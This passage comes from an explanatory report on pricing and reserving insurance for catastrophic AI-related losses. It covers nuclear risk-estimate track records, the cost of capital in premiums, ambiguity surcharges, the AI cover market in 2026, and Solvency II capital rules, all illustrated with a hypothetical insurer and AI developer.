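| All reactors, with Fukushima as one accident | 3 | 14,400 | 4,800 reactor-years |
| All reactors, with Fukushima as three | 5 | 14,400 | 2,880 reactor-years |
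| All reactors, with a wider list of accidents | 11 | 14,400 | 1,309 reactor-years |

The US row is a rough count of about 100 reactors over 45 years. The counts of three and five come from *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012). The wider list and the world total of 14,400 reactor-years come from a press report that Fuller Treacy Money reposted as *Physicist Reviews Nuclear Meltdowns*. That list goes back to the 1950s and includes reactor types no longer in commercial use. Chernobyl, which is in all three worldwide counts, was a Soviet design that Rasmussen's team did not study.

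At Fukushima, one tsunami led to three core melts. The right count is three for estimating how many reactors will melt and one for estimating how often disasters happen. Alder must likewise choose whether to count a single failure that produces 2,000 claims as one event or 2,000.

The US row is the fairest test because it covers the reactors the estimate was about. At 1 in 20,000, the expected number of accidents in 4,500 reactor-years is about 0.2, and the chance of at least one is 20%. The record therefore doesn't refute the estimate. Robert Budnitz, who sat on the review panel, later called the study's frequencies "more or less right", according to Bartel. But one accident only weakly supports the estimate, because it is consistent with any true rate from about 1 in 800 to 1 in 180,000.

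Nuclear models have a worse record on severe accidents. Sornette and colleagues note that typical models put large releases of radioactivity at no more than 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. At that rate, about 0.1 such releases would have been expected worldwide by 2012, but between two and four had occurred. They also analyzed the costs of 99 nuclear incidents from a database that Sovacool had compiled. Losses above $1 billion were about 100 times as frequent as the models of the 1970s implied, and the costs followed a Pareto distribution with a very heavy tail (an exponent of about 0.7). Incidents became about 70% less frequent after Chernobyl, but the share that became very expensive did not fall noticeably.

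The factor of 100 probably overstates the modelers' error. The 99 incidents include accidents at other kinds of nuclear facility, and their costs include lost production, whereas Rasmussen's team counted the cost of moving people, cleaning land and keeping contaminated food and water from the public. But the models did have a gap, because they treated each reactor separately and so could not represent an accident like Fukushima, in which one event disabled several reactors.

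Other studies did not expose that gap. German engineers got similar results for their Biblis plant, but they used similar techniques, so the agreement does little to show that the techniques were sound. In a later study, the NRC advised caution with any core-damage frequency below 1 in 100,000 a year, because the models might leave something out. Crane's 1% is far above that level, but the NRC had much better data on pumps and valves than Crane has on AI safeguards.

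### Gen Re's objection that a model always returns a figure

Gen Re thinks that for some events, such as the failure of a widely shared AI model, there is nothing to test. A catastrophe model used to price such an event "returns a figure regardless", but the figure comes from an assumption about probabilities that nobody has estimated.

In the 1950s, nuclear power regulators polled experts on the chance of a major reactor accident, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. Some experts refused to give a number. The regulators reported a chance of about 1 in a million per reactor-year, but admitted that no one would ever know the exact number. In the 1960s they hired a contractor, who calculated a probability between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion a year. At the lower probability, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times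 the age of the universe before a major accident. The article says the regulators recognized that the calculation was no use to them.

Gen Re's alternative is to limit the loss by contract. In its invented portfolio, the 4,000 policyholders that share a coding assistant could claim $8 billion. If each policy paid at most $100,000 for losses from a shared software supplier, they could claim at most $400 million, or about 2.7 years of premiums for the whole portfolio. That limit holds whatever the probability of an attack, but only if the insurer knows which policyholders use which suppliers. If the attack came through a supplier that the insurer had not mapped, all 10,000 policyholders might claim, for a total of $1 billion.

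Actuaries can reply that they have worked without claims data before. Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, points out that cyber insurers used scenarios, catastrophe models and limits on accumulation before they had much claims history. Bayesian statistics also lets an actuary state ignorance in a form that people can use. Suppose Crane gives a 45% chance that the true yearly probability of the Brant attack is 0.1%, a 45% chance that it is 1%, and a 10% chance that it is 5%. The average is almost exactly 1%, and half of it comes from the 10% chance that the risk is high. Crane can then work out in advance how it should react to new evidence:

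| What happens next | New estimate |
|---|---|
| Ten years without an attack | 0.8% a year |
| An attack in the first year | 3% a year |

Crane would have to justify those weights, and a critic could dispute them. The calculation does not show that they are right, so it does not answer Gen Re's complaint about where the numbers come from.

Gen Re's limits don't remove the need for a probability. An insurer that accepts a possible loss of $400 million has to charge for it, and if it charges $4 million a year, it is assuming, before expenses, that the full loss will happen less than once a century. Gen Re makes a strong case for capping losses wherever a contract can, and for distrusting any precise figure beyond that. But a government deciding whether to regulate Brant has no contract that caps the harm, so it is better off with an openly uncertain estimate than with none.

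### Whether test scores can replace claims

Developers already test AI models heavily, and Trout and colleagues propose that insurers use the results as "quasi-actuarial data" until real claims arrive. An evaluator would run a customer's AI system through simulations of its daily work and count the failures to estimate how often they occur. Specialists would also attack the system on purpose (red teaming) to see how much damage it could do. The results would describe that customer's current system, unlike an average of past claims.

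Estimating failure rates from tests could work for common failures. If a customer service agent grants 30 wrong refunds in 10,000 simulated conversations, and the company expects a million real ones next year, the insurer can expect about 3,000 wrong refunds. But if no catastrophe occurs in 10,000 tests, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 10,000, which allows up to 300 catastrophes a year over a million real tasks. To show from tests alone that a catastrophe happens less than once a century, the evaluator would need about 300 million tests without one, and all of them would have to resemble real use.

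The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re objected in June 2026 that current AI evaluation methods "were not designed for underwriting and are not fit for that ...". It said the tests tend to measure performance more than behavior in real conditions (Mixides, 2026, *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods*). Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* quotes the broker's objection and adds that an error rate changes with the test, the evaluator and the version of the model. A pass mark also leaves out information that Xu and colleagues consider essential for pricing, such as the value of what the agent could destroy and whether the policy would pay for it.

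Ed Pocock of Gallagher Re also warns that developers who aim for the same benchmark scores may make their models more alike, which would make one fault more likely to affect several of them. Insurers may be unable to test the most capable models, since Anthropic first released its Mythos model only to a vetted group. In *Anthropic's Fourth Way*, Pocock still calls robust evaluation critical to the AI insurance market, but he says the methods have to improve a great deal.

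AIUC also has a conflict of interest, because it certifies AI systems, then arranges insurance for them, and earns money when a system passes. In their report, which AIUC staff led, Trout and colleagues argue that insurers have better incentives than other evaluators because they pay when they misjudge a risk. That is a good argument for an insurer that keeps the risk. But according to Insurance Thought Leadership, Beazley issues the policies that AIUC sells, so AIUC's incentive depends on how much it loses when claims come in. CSIS suggests that governments license independent organizations to verify AI systems, which would separate certification from insurance sales. The customer might still pay the verifier, though, as companies pay the agencies that rate their debt.

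For now, test scores are more useful for comparing customers than for estimating how often a catastrophe will happen, but even the comparison needs checking. Insurance Thought Leadership's Joerg Proeve has not seen anyone publicly link a test result to the frequency and cost of claims. Insurers could start by recording each customer's score when they sell a policy. If customers with poor scores claim no more than the others, the scores are no use for pricing.

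### When an estimate expires

An estimate for the Brant attack can go out of date before the policy ends. Trout and colleagues write that the length of task AI agents can complete without help doubles about every four months. Over t months, it grows by a factor of:

Growth = 2^(t/4)

The length of task that agents can manage doubles three times during a one-year policy, so agents that could manage a 10-hour task at the start could manage an 80-hour task by the end. If Crane made an estimate in January and still used it for one-year policies sold that December, the last of those policies would end almost two years after the estimate, when agents could manage tasks about 64 times as long.

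An eightfold increase in task length may not increase risk eightfold, because defenders can use better models too and longer tasks may not be what limits an attacker. Trout and colleagues estimate that AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew about 350% a year, so incidents per use fell by about 80% over those two years. They warn that the data are noisy, and they think the worst incidents are becoming more severe. Crane's 1% estimate describes a product that Brant will soon replace, and Crane can't tell from these trends whether the estimate is becoming too high or too low.

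Crane should therefore tie each assumption to events that would make it unreliable:

| Event | What Crane should estimate again |
|---|---|
| Brant releases a more capable model or gives its agents new permissions | The number of serious attacks and the failure rate of every safeguard |
| Brant's monitoring misses a real intrusion | The 10% failure rate for monitoring |
| Many customers move from trials to daily use | How many businesses an attack could reach |
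| Victims of a similar attack take weeks to contain it | The probabilities of the $10 billion and $100 billion attacks |
| A court rules on whether developers are liable for misuse | How much of the harm Brant would owe |
| An attack spreads through any developer's customers | The whole estimate |

Some standards already require new technical tests every quarter, according to Trout and colleagues. Crane can act on new test results during a policy only if the contract lets it change the price or the cover. Otherwise it has to wait for renewal. It could also sell three-month policies. Task length would grow by about 70% during each one, and Brant would risk losing its cover four times a year.

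## Setting a premium

Crane estimates a 1% chance of the Brant attack each year, and its policy would pay up to $500 million. The premium must cover the average payout, Crane's expenses, and the cost of keeping $500 million available in case the attack happens.

### Building the price

The expected payout is $5 million a year (1% × $500 million), assuming that any attack uses up the whole limit. In the smallest version of the attack, Brant would owe only $300 million, and allowing for that would lower the expected payout to $3.6 million. Crane uses the higher figure because a court might make Brant pay for more of the harm.

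Capital costs much more. Crane has to be able to pay the full $500 million after an attack, so its shareholders have to leave that much money in safe investments, and one claim could take all of it. Suppose they want 8% a year for this, on top of what the investments earn:

Premium before expenses = probability × limit + cost of capital × capital held

For Brant's policy, this is 1% × $500 million + 8% × $500 million = $45 million, or 9% of the limit. The second term, $40 million, is the risk load, which is the amount an insurer charges for bearing risk, on top of expected loss and expenses. If commissions and other expenses were 10% of the premium, Brant would pay $45 million / 0.9 = $50 million.

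### Why the probability hardly affects the price

Crane estimates the yearly chance of an attack at between 0.1% and 5%. At 0.1%, the premium before expenses is $0.5 million + $40 million = $40.5 million. At 5%, it is $25 million + $40 million = $65 million. A fiftyfold increase in the probability therefore raises the premium by about 60%.

An outsider therefore can't work out Crane's estimate from the premium. Dividing the premium by the limit gives 9%, nine times Crane's estimate. Someone who knows about the cost of capital can subtract it, but has to guess the rate. If shareholders wanted 7%, a $45 million premium would imply a 2% chance of an attack. If they wanted 8.9%, it would imply 0.1%.

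Other pricing rules respond more to the probability. Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992), in *Pricing Insurance and Warranties*, describe one that adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the expected loss. Xu and colleagues add a multiple of the average loss over the worst 5% of outcomes. This table applies both rules to Crane's policy, with multiples chosen so that all three prices agree at 1%:

| Yearly chance of an attack | 8% on $500 million of capital | 0.8 × standard deviation | 0.4 × average of the worst 5% |
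|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $40.5 million | $13 million | $4.5 million |
| 1% | $45 million | $45 million | $45 million |
| 5% | $65 million | $112 million | $225 million |

Hogarth and Kunreuther found little guidance in the actuarial literature on what multiple of the standard deviation to use. At a 0.1% chance, the rule in the last column would give Crane's shareholders $4 million a year for risking $500 million, a return of less than 1%. The shareholders would probably refuse, so the capital rule is the realistic one for an insurer that has to set aside the whole limit.

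That limits how much Crane can reward Brant for being careful. Trout and colleagues want insurers to cut premiums for customers with good safeguards. They note that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% and that nuclear insurers' prices vary by up to about 40% depending on engineering reports. But if Brant halved the chance of an attack, Crane's expected payout would fall by only $2.5 million, less than 6% of the premium. Crane could justify a larger discount only if it also needed less capital.

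### What diversification would change

Suppose Crane sold 100 policies like Brant's to companies whose losses were independent. With a 1% chance of a claim on each policy in a year, there is a 99.7% chance of four claims or fewer, so $2 billion of capital would be enough in at least 199 years out of 200. Crane would not need the $50 billion it would take to pay 100 claims, because that many in one year would be practically impossible.

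That is $20 million per policy, which costs $1.6 million at 8%. The premium falls to $5 million + $1.6 million = $6.6 million, and most of it now pays for expected claims. The same calculation at the ends of Crane's range shows how much more the probability matters:

| Yearly chance of a claim | Premium for one policy alone | Premium per policy, 100 independent policies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $40.5 million | $0.9 million |
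| 1% | $45 million | $6.6 million |
| 5% | $65 million | $29.4 million |

If losses are independent, the premium at a 5% probability of loss is more than 30 times the premium at 0.1%. An insurer would therefore have a strong reason to estimate the probability well, and outsiders could learn something about it from the insurer's prices.

Crane can't reduce the capital it needs per policy by insuring 100 businesses that all use Brant's model, because one attack could produce 100 claims and Crane would need capital for all of them. It could do better by combining the Brant policy with unrelated business, such as hurricane insurance, because the same capital can back both. A large insurer with many kinds of risk might therefore charge Brant well under $45 million, even if it is no more optimistic than Crane about the attack.

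### When ambiguity should raise a premium

The calculations so far treat the probability as known. Crane's real problem includes ambiguity, which is uncertainty about what the probability itself is.

Ambiguity should not change the price of a single policy if the insurer is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about its average profit. With Crane's weights from the last section (45% on a yearly chance of 0.1%, 45% on 1% and 10% on 5%), the average chance is still about 1% and the expected payout is still $5 million, so the insurer would charge the same as if it knew the probability was 1%.

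Hogarth and Kunreuther show that, under standard economic theory, even an insurer that dislikes risk should charge the same premium in both cases. In each case, Crane has a 1% chance of paying $500 million and otherwise pays nothing. The premium should also be the same when an insurer has many policies that always suffer losses together.

Several independent policies that share one unknown probability are different. In Hogarth and Kunreuther's example, an insurer has two such policies. One expert puts the chance of a loss on each at 10%, another puts it at 30%, and the insurer trusts them equally:

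| | No loss | One loss | Two losses | Average number of losses | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability known to be 20% | 64% | 32% | 4% | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| Either 10% or 30% | 65% | 30% | 5% | 0.4 | 0.34 |

If the insurer averages the experts' estimates, their disagreement doesn't change the expected loss on two policies. It does make a loss on both more likely, because if the pessimistic expert is right, both policies are riskier than the insurer assumed. A risk-neutral insurer would ignore this, but one that dislikes large losses or has to hold capital against them would charge a higher premium.

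The effect grows with the number of policies. If Crane's 100 independent policies all shared the unknown probability described above, Crane would need enough capital for nine claims instead of four, or $4.5 billion, to be able to pay its claims in 199 years out of 200. The premium would rise 30%, from $6.6 million to about $8.6 million per policy, although the expected payout would be the same.

Competition gives insurers another reason to charge for ambiguity. If five insurers estimate the same unclear risk and the lowest bid wins, the winner is likely to be the one that underestimated the risk most. Economists call this the winner's curse. Hogarth and Kunreuther credit Jeryl Mumpower with applying it to insurance for ambiguous risks. Each insurer can protect itself by adding a surcharge that grows with the uncertainty.

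### What actuaries and underwriters charge in experiments

In practice, insurers charge more when a probability is ambiguous, even where the theory gives them no reason to. Hogarth and Kunreuther asked professional actuaries to imagine advising a computer manufacturer on the price of a warranty. Versions of the question differed in whether the probability of a breakdown was precise or ambiguous, and in whether breakdowns were independent or would all happen together.

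The actuaries suggested considerably higher prices when the probability was ambiguous. They did so even when all the breakdowns would happen together, where standard theory predicts that ambiguity makes no difference. They also suggested higher prices for breakdowns that would happen together than for independent ones, as the theory predicts.

Interviews with actuaries at a large insurance company suggested an explanation. The actuaries first looked at the largest possible loss and how the new risk would fit with the insurer's existing business. If the risk was acceptable, they calculated the expected loss and then adjusted it upward by judgment. One such rule is:

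Premium = (1 + a) × expected loss

In this rule, *a* is larger when the actuary is less sure of the figures. The rule raises the price of any ambiguous risk, whether or not the ambiguity makes a very bad year more likely. The actuary also has to defend the recommended price to an underwriter, who decides whether to insure the risk, and a cautious price may be easier to defend.

The two researchers' earlier experiments had found that this dislike of ambiguity grew stronger as losses became less likely, which makes it particularly relevant to catastrophes. In *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993) then surveyed underwriters and reinsurers as well as actuaries, and found that all three groups disliked ambiguity.

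Later work asked whether the source of the ambiguity matters. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, sent US insurers an online questionnaire about 1,000 homes exposed to flood, hurricane or fire. A damaged home would cost the insurer $100,000. Two modeling companies gave advice on the yearly probability, in one of three forms:

| Situation | One company's estimate | The other company's estimate |
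|---|---|---|
| Known risk | 1% | 1% |
| Imprecise advice | Between 0.5% and 2% | Between 0.5% and 2% |
| Conflicting advice | 0.5% | 2% |

The insurers gave the lowest premium they would charge for one year, excluding expenses and the cost of capital. On average, they charged 25% to 30% more when the risk was ambiguous than when it was known. They charged 8.5% more for floods and 13.9% more for hurricanes when advice was conflicting than when it was imprecise, but 8.3% less for fires. Cabantous and colleagues suggest that insurers see little ambiguity in house fires, for which they normally have plenty of data.

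The 25% to 30% increase probably overstates the dislike of ambiguity. The midpoint between 0.5% and 2% is 1.25%, not 1%, so an insurer that averaged the two figures would raise its price by 25%, from $1,000 to $1,250 per home. The comparison between imprecise and conflicting advice doesn't have this problem, because both kinds of advice use the same two figures.

Cabantous and colleagues predicted that insurers would blame imprecise advice on a hard question but conflicting advice on an incompetent adviser. Crane's advice conflicts: Ana puts the chance of the attack at 0.8% a year, and Ben puts it at 4%. If Ana and Ben had met beforehand and agreed on a range of 0.8% to 4%, Crane might well have charged less, even though it would have learned nothing new about the attack.

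The surcharge would matter less for Crane's policy than for an ordinary one. Adding 30% to Crane's expected payout would raise the premium by $1.5 million, or about 3%, while adding 30% to the whole premium would make Brant pay another $13.5 million.

### Nuclear insurance

When US insurers formed pools in the 1950s to cover the liability of nuclear power plants, they had no reactor accidents to count, so they set their first rates by judgment. In case those rates turned out too high, the pools put much of each premium into a reserve and, about ten years later, refunded what they had not needed for claims.

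Crane could offer Brant the same arrangement. But ten years without an attack would lower Crane's estimate of the yearly chance of one only from 1% to 0.8%, which would cut the premium by $1 million a year. Any larger refund would have to come out of what Crane charges for capital, and its shareholders would have to agree to share the benefit of years without an attack.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) presents nuclear insurance as an example of successful pricing with little loss data. Trout, who also led the AIUC report, cites a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers expected a serious reactor accident about once in 400 reactor-years, 50 times as often as the *Reactor Safety Study* had estimated. He interprets a 1992 study of accident data as showing that the insurers' estimate was closer to the truth.

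Judged by the accident counts in the last section, the insurers' figure was about 11 times too high for US commercial reactors, and the engineers' figure was about 4 times too low. The insurers' figure was closer on the widest worldwide count.

It is also doubtful that the insurers believed the 1 in 400 figure. Unless the 1981 study removed the cost of capital correctly, it would have counted part of the risk load as expected accidents, just as an outsider would by inferring a 9% chance from Crane's premium. The insurers may have charged enough to make a large, unfamiliar risk worth taking.

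### Cyber catastrophe bonds

Catastrophe bonds show more directly what investors charge for risk. Investors put money into a collateral account, and the insurer can take the money if a specified catastrophe happens. Otherwise, the investors get it back when the bond matures. In the meantime, they earn a spread, which is a yearly payment on top of what the collateral earns.

The first widely marketed cyber catastrophe bonds, from late 2023, paid spreads of roughly 9% to 13% a year, while their modeled expected losses were a few percent at most. Investors in a bond with an expected loss of 2% and a spread of 10% would earn 8% a year for bearing the risk, the same as Crane's shareholders. Both have to commit the full amount in advance, which Trout and colleagues say is why bond cover is expensive. They estimate that catastrophe bonds make up only about 0.5% of the cyber market.

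A high spread could also mean that investors don't trust the model. If they thought the true expected loss was 4%, the same 10% spread would give them 6% for bearing risk. We can't tell from the price alone whether investors want a large reward for risk or think a loss is more likely than modeled. Nor can we tell from the ratio of the price to the modeled loss, which is five for this bond and nine for Crane's premium.

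### The market for AI cover in late 2026

Some insurers now sell affirmative AI cover, which explicitly includes AI losses. The reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Trout and colleagues give the same maximum for AI-specific policies. AIUC and Testudo, a British firm, also sell AI cover and have links to Lloyd's.

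Other companies aim at smaller customers or narrower risks. In September, CFC added AI cover to its intellectual property policy (McGee, 2026, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*). From January 1, 2027, Cowbell will offer small and medium-sized US businesses a policy for losses outside standard cyber and general liability cover (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*). The losses it may pay for include misdirected transactions, runaway charges for AI use, and claims for injury or discrimination (National Law Review, *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*).

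Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, wants to monitor every AI agent a company runs, block harmful actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money. It has raised $10 million, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). That would cover a fifth of one maximum claim under Munich Re's policy.

Insurers often price AI policies by running simulations to measure a system's error rate. As the last section explained, these tests can measure common errors but not the chance of a catastrophe. They suit the policies now on sale, which mostly cover one customer's losses from its own systems. For a failure that affects many customers at once, Trout and colleagues recommend a separate loading for accumulation, which they say is the most uncertain part of the price.

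The limits are too small for frontier developers. A $50 million policy is a tenth the size of Crane's, and would cover 0.25% of the $20 billion that Brant could pay before going bankrupt. In the Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times republished, Testudo's chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, said the largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He sells AI insurance, so he has reason to stress the shortage, but no insurer in the article claims to offer that much. Developers may still want a small policy to show investors and regulators that an outsider has examined the risk and accepted some of it.

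Ordinary businesses may not know they need AI cover. Lucas (2026) says in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that most haven't checked their policies for the new exclusions.

The best-known price for catastrophic AI cover is an estimate by Trout, based on conversations with an unstated number of insurers. If the law required frontier developers to buy cover for specific catastrophes, he thinks a few large insurers might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of it, at a premium of about 6% to 10% of the limit. He expects the market to fail for limits much above $500 million. Trout works for AIUC, although it did not fund the paper.

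Those rates are far above the typical ones he gives for existing insurance:

| Cover | Premium as a share of the limit | Premium for a $500 million limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 0.05% to 0.5% | $0.25 million to $2.5 million |
| Technology companies' professional liability | 0.3% to 3% | $1.5 million to $15 million |
| Catastrophic AI risk, if the law required it | 6% to 10% | $30 million to $50 million |
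| Crane's policy | 9% | $45 million |

Crane's premium falls inside the 6% to 10% range, but this doesn't support its 1% estimate of the yearly chance of an attack. At an 8% cost of capital, any chance up to 2% would give a premium between 8% and 10% of the limit. A 6% premium would not cover Crane's cost of capital, so an insurer quoting it would need cheaper capital or other business to share the capital with. The range is better evidence of what insurers want for tying up several hundred million dollars than of how likely they think a catastrophe is.

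### Why competition can push prices below cost

Trout expects ambiguity to raise the price of AI cover and competition to lower it. An insurer that enters early can win customers and collect claims data that its rivals lack. It may therefore accept a loss at first and plan to correct its prices later.

This can work for wrong refunds or copied images, where an insurer that charges too little will soon see too many claims. It is much more dangerous for a catastrophe. If a rival sold Brant the $500 million policy for $3 million a year, it would be charging less than the expected payout, but it would have a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim and collecting $30 million in premiums. The policy would look profitable on its results, and the rival might get no useful claims data until the first claim, which could cost it $500 million.

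A weak insurer can undercut a strong one even if both agree on the probability. Suppose a rival sells the same policy with only $100 million of capital behind it. It can't lose more than that, so its expected payout is $1 million a year, and its capital costs another $8 million. It could charge $9 million, a fifth of Crane's price, but after an attack Brant would collect about $100 million instead of $500 million. Trout wants any insurance requirement to exclude insurers without a strong financial rating, partly to prevent this kind of underpricing.

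Terrorism insurance shows how much prices can rise after a catastrophe. Before September 11, 2001, US insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Insurers then excluded terrorism or raised prices sharply. The premium per dollar of cover for Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold.

An insurer's published results may give little warning that its prices are too low. Analysts often look at the loss ratio, which is claims divided by premiums. In 2017, the year of NotPetya, cyber insurers' loss ratio was 32.4%, below the 40% to 60% that Trout says insurers usually aim for. Trout takes this as a sign that they had priced catastrophic attacks fairly well, but the cyber figures would have missed the NotPetya losses that Merck and Mondelez claimed under property policies.

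For Crane's policy, the average loss ratio would be $5 million / $45 million, or 11%, which looks like overcharging to anyone who ignores the cost of capital. The actual ratio would be zero in most years and about 1,100% in the year of an attack. The rival charging $3 million would also report a ratio of zero in every year before an attack.

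## Reporting capital and reserves to insurance regulators

Once Brant has paid its $50 million premium, Crane has to show its insurance regulator how much it owes policyholders and whether it could pay after a very bad year. The figures depend on where Crane reports. On the day the policy starts, Crane would show a liability of about $35 million for it under current EU rules and $50 million under US rules. (To keep the figures simple, suppose that Crane has no other business and pays its $5 million of expenses on the first day.)

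### Reserves and capital

A reserve is money for obligations an insurer has already taken on, including unpaid claims from past events and claims that may arise before current policies end. Capital is what the insurer owns beyond its reserves, and it absorbs losses that are larger than expected. Crane expects to pay an average of $5 million on the Brant policy, so that would be its reserve with no margin for caution. After an attack, the reserve would cover 1% of the $500 million claim, and capital would have to cover the rest.

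Regulators want insurers to build in caution somewhere because customers pay in advance and can't easily check whether the insurer will be able to pay their claims. Shareholders can lose only what they have invested, so they may gain from running an insurer with too little capital, like the rival in the last section that backed a $500 million policy with $100 million.

A regulator can demand conservative estimates in the reserves, a large amount of capital, or both. Conservative reserves lower reported profit and so limit dividends, but they hide what the insurer expects to pay. Requiring more capital instead keeps that forecast separate from the buffer. If a regulator demands both, insurers may have to hold money twice for the same uncertainty. *European Commission Adopts Amendments to the Solvency II Delegated Regulation* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, describes the latest EU changes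 as an attempt to reduce "unjustified layers of prudence".

### The three amounts in Solvency II

Solvency II is the EU's set of rules for insurers, in force since 2016. The UK kept a modified version after leaving the EU. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/138/EC* (2009) defines an insurer's reserves as the sum of a best estimate and a risk margin. The best estimate is the probability-weighted average of future payments, with no margin for caution. The best estimate for the Brant policy is $5 million.

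The risk margin covers what another insurer would want for taking over the policy. That insurer would need capital behind it, and its shareholders would expect a return. The formula in the PRA's *Technical Provisions*, part of the rulebook of the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), adds up the cost of that capital over the life of the obligations:

Risk margin = rate × Σ [capital required after t years × taper / (1 + interest rate)^(t+1)]

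The taper reduces the weight of capital needed in later years. It makes no difference to a policy that lasts one year, so if we ignore interest, Crane's risk margin is just the rate times $500 million:

| Whose rate | Rate | Amount for the Brant policy |
|---|---|---|
| EU, until January 29, 2027 | 6% | $30 million |
| EU, from January 30, 2027 | 4.75% | $23.75 million |
| UK | 4% | $20 million |
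| Crane's shareholders | 8% | $40 million |

The 6% rate comes from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2015), and the 4% rate from a UK regulation, *Calculation of risk margin*. The EU is lowering its rate as part of a reform that began with the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2025/2* (2025). The Actuarial Association of Europe's *Solvency II 2020 Review* (2025) estimates the resulting cut in the risk margin at about 21%.

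The European Commission expects insurers to put the capital freed by the reform into productive investments, according to the explanatory memorandum to its *Commission Delegated Regulation amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2025). The regulation also introduces a taper for long-lasting obligations. The 21% reduction was not based on a judgement that insured risks had become safer. The risk margin therefore partly reflects what governments want insurers to do with their money, and a lower figure in 2027 would not be evidence that AI risk has fallen.

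The third amount is the capital requirement. An insurer must hold enough capital to absorb its 1-in-200 loss over one year. With a 1% chance of an attack, Crane needs slightly less than $500 million, because the reserve already covers part of the claim. An insurer that falls below the requirement must give its regulator a recovery plan, and one that falls below a lower minimum can lose its license.

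### What the standard formula does with AI losses

An insurer can calculate its capital requirement with a standard formula or, if the regulator approves, with its own model. Crane could put the Brant attack directly into its own model. The standard formula covers natural catastrophes, such as windstorms and earthquakes, and a short list of man-made ones, including liability claims, but it has no separate entry for AI or cyberattacks.

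For liability catastrophes, the 2015 rules set the assumed loss at a fixed share of the coming year's premiums, which is 100% for most general liability policies. Crane's charge would be $50 million, a tenth of the $500 million it could owe. Other parts of the formula would add something for ordinary claims, but far less than the remaining $450 million.

A charge based on premiums also rewards underpricing. If the rival that sold the same policy for $3 million used the standard formula, its liability catastrophe charge would be only $3 million, even though a regulator would want the rival to hold at least as much capital as Crane.

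The European Commission's new rules, published in February as *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/269* (2026), don't appear to fix this. The main changes the Commission lists include new figures for natural catastrophes, to reflect climate research and recent disasters, and a simpler calculation for man-made ones, but nothing for AI or cyber catastrophes. Insurers will also be able to treat cover from state-backed reinsurers of last resort much like private reinsurance, which would help if a government ever set up such a reinsurer for AI.

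### Events not in data

The best estimate should average over everything that could happen, but many insurers calculate it by projecting past claims forward. The PRA (2024) warns that this is unlikely to be enough on its own, because the record may not contain every possible event. Insurers call the missing events "events not in data", or ENID. An older name is "binary events", but the PRA dislikes it because an event can be missing from the data without being rare or extreme.

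Insurers can allow for these events by multiplying the average from the record by an uplift. In 2011, Lloyd's encouraged its insurers to calculate the uplift as the true average divided by the average of only the losses they could realistically foresee. *Binary Events Loading for Solvency II Technical Provisions* (Krvavych, 2015) derives a formula for this ratio.

Suppose losses follow a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the loss has a normal distribution, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The true average loss is:

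True average = e^(μ + σ²/2)

The insurer has seen losses only up to some point that a loss stays below with probability p. In terms of the standard normal distribution, that point is z_p, so the largest loss in the record is e^(μ + σz_p). To average the losses below it, we multiply each loss, e^(μ + σz), by the normal density φ(z), integrate up to z_p, and divide by p. Because e^(σz) × φ(z) equals e^(σ²/2) × φ(z − σ), the integral is the true average times a normal probability:

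Observed average = true average × Φ(z_p − σ) / p

Here Φ is the normal distribution function. Dividing the true average by the observed one gives:

Uplift = p / Φ(z_p − σ)

The typical size of a loss, μ, cancels out, so the uplift depends only on the percentile the data reach and how spread out the losses are, σ. If the data reach the 99th percentile, z_p is 2.326. With σ = 1.5, the uplift is 0.99 / Φ(0.826) = 1.24, so an insurer whose record averages $10 million would reserve $12.4 million. With σ = 2, the uplift is 1.58 and the reserve is $15.8 million.

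| Data reach | σ = 1 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 1.28 | 1.70 | 2.63 |
| 99th percentile | 1.09 | 1.24 | 1.58 |
| 99.5th percentile | 1.06 | 1.16 | 1.39 |

The insurer has to choose both the row and the column. Twenty years of claims can't show whether the worst was a 1-in-20-year event or a 1-in-200-year one, so the insurer can't use them to show that its data include a 1-in-100-year event and therefore reach the 99th percentile. It usually estimates σ from the same record, which lacks the largest losses, so the estimate tends to be too low. The lognormal shape is also an assumption about losses nobody has seen, and a Pareto distribution fitted to the same data could give a much larger uplift.

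Even the arithmetic has caused trouble. Krvavych found insurers using two approximations, one of which leaves out the p at the top of the formula. He gives the example of a portfolio with data that reach a 1-in-50-year event and a standard deviation of 18.5% of the average. The better approximation adds 1.1% to the reserve and the cruder one adds 3.2%, while the exact answer is about 1.2%. (These figures are much smaller than those in the table because the total reserves of a large portfolio vary far less than the cost of a single catastrophe.)

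The uplift is useless for Crane, which has no claims from attacks like this one. Its average recorded loss is therefore zero, and multiplying that by 1.58 still gives zero. The method can correct a record that lacks its largest losses, but not one that lacks the whole type of event. The PRA also does not accept a simple percentage uplift without a justification.

Crane can instead add the event's probability times its cost, which gives the same $5 million as before. Alder should do the same for the 600 professional liability policies it left off its first map. If there is a 0.2% chance that all of them pay their full $1 million limit, the best estimate should include 0.2% × $600 million = $1.2 million.

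### When the probability falls to 0.5%

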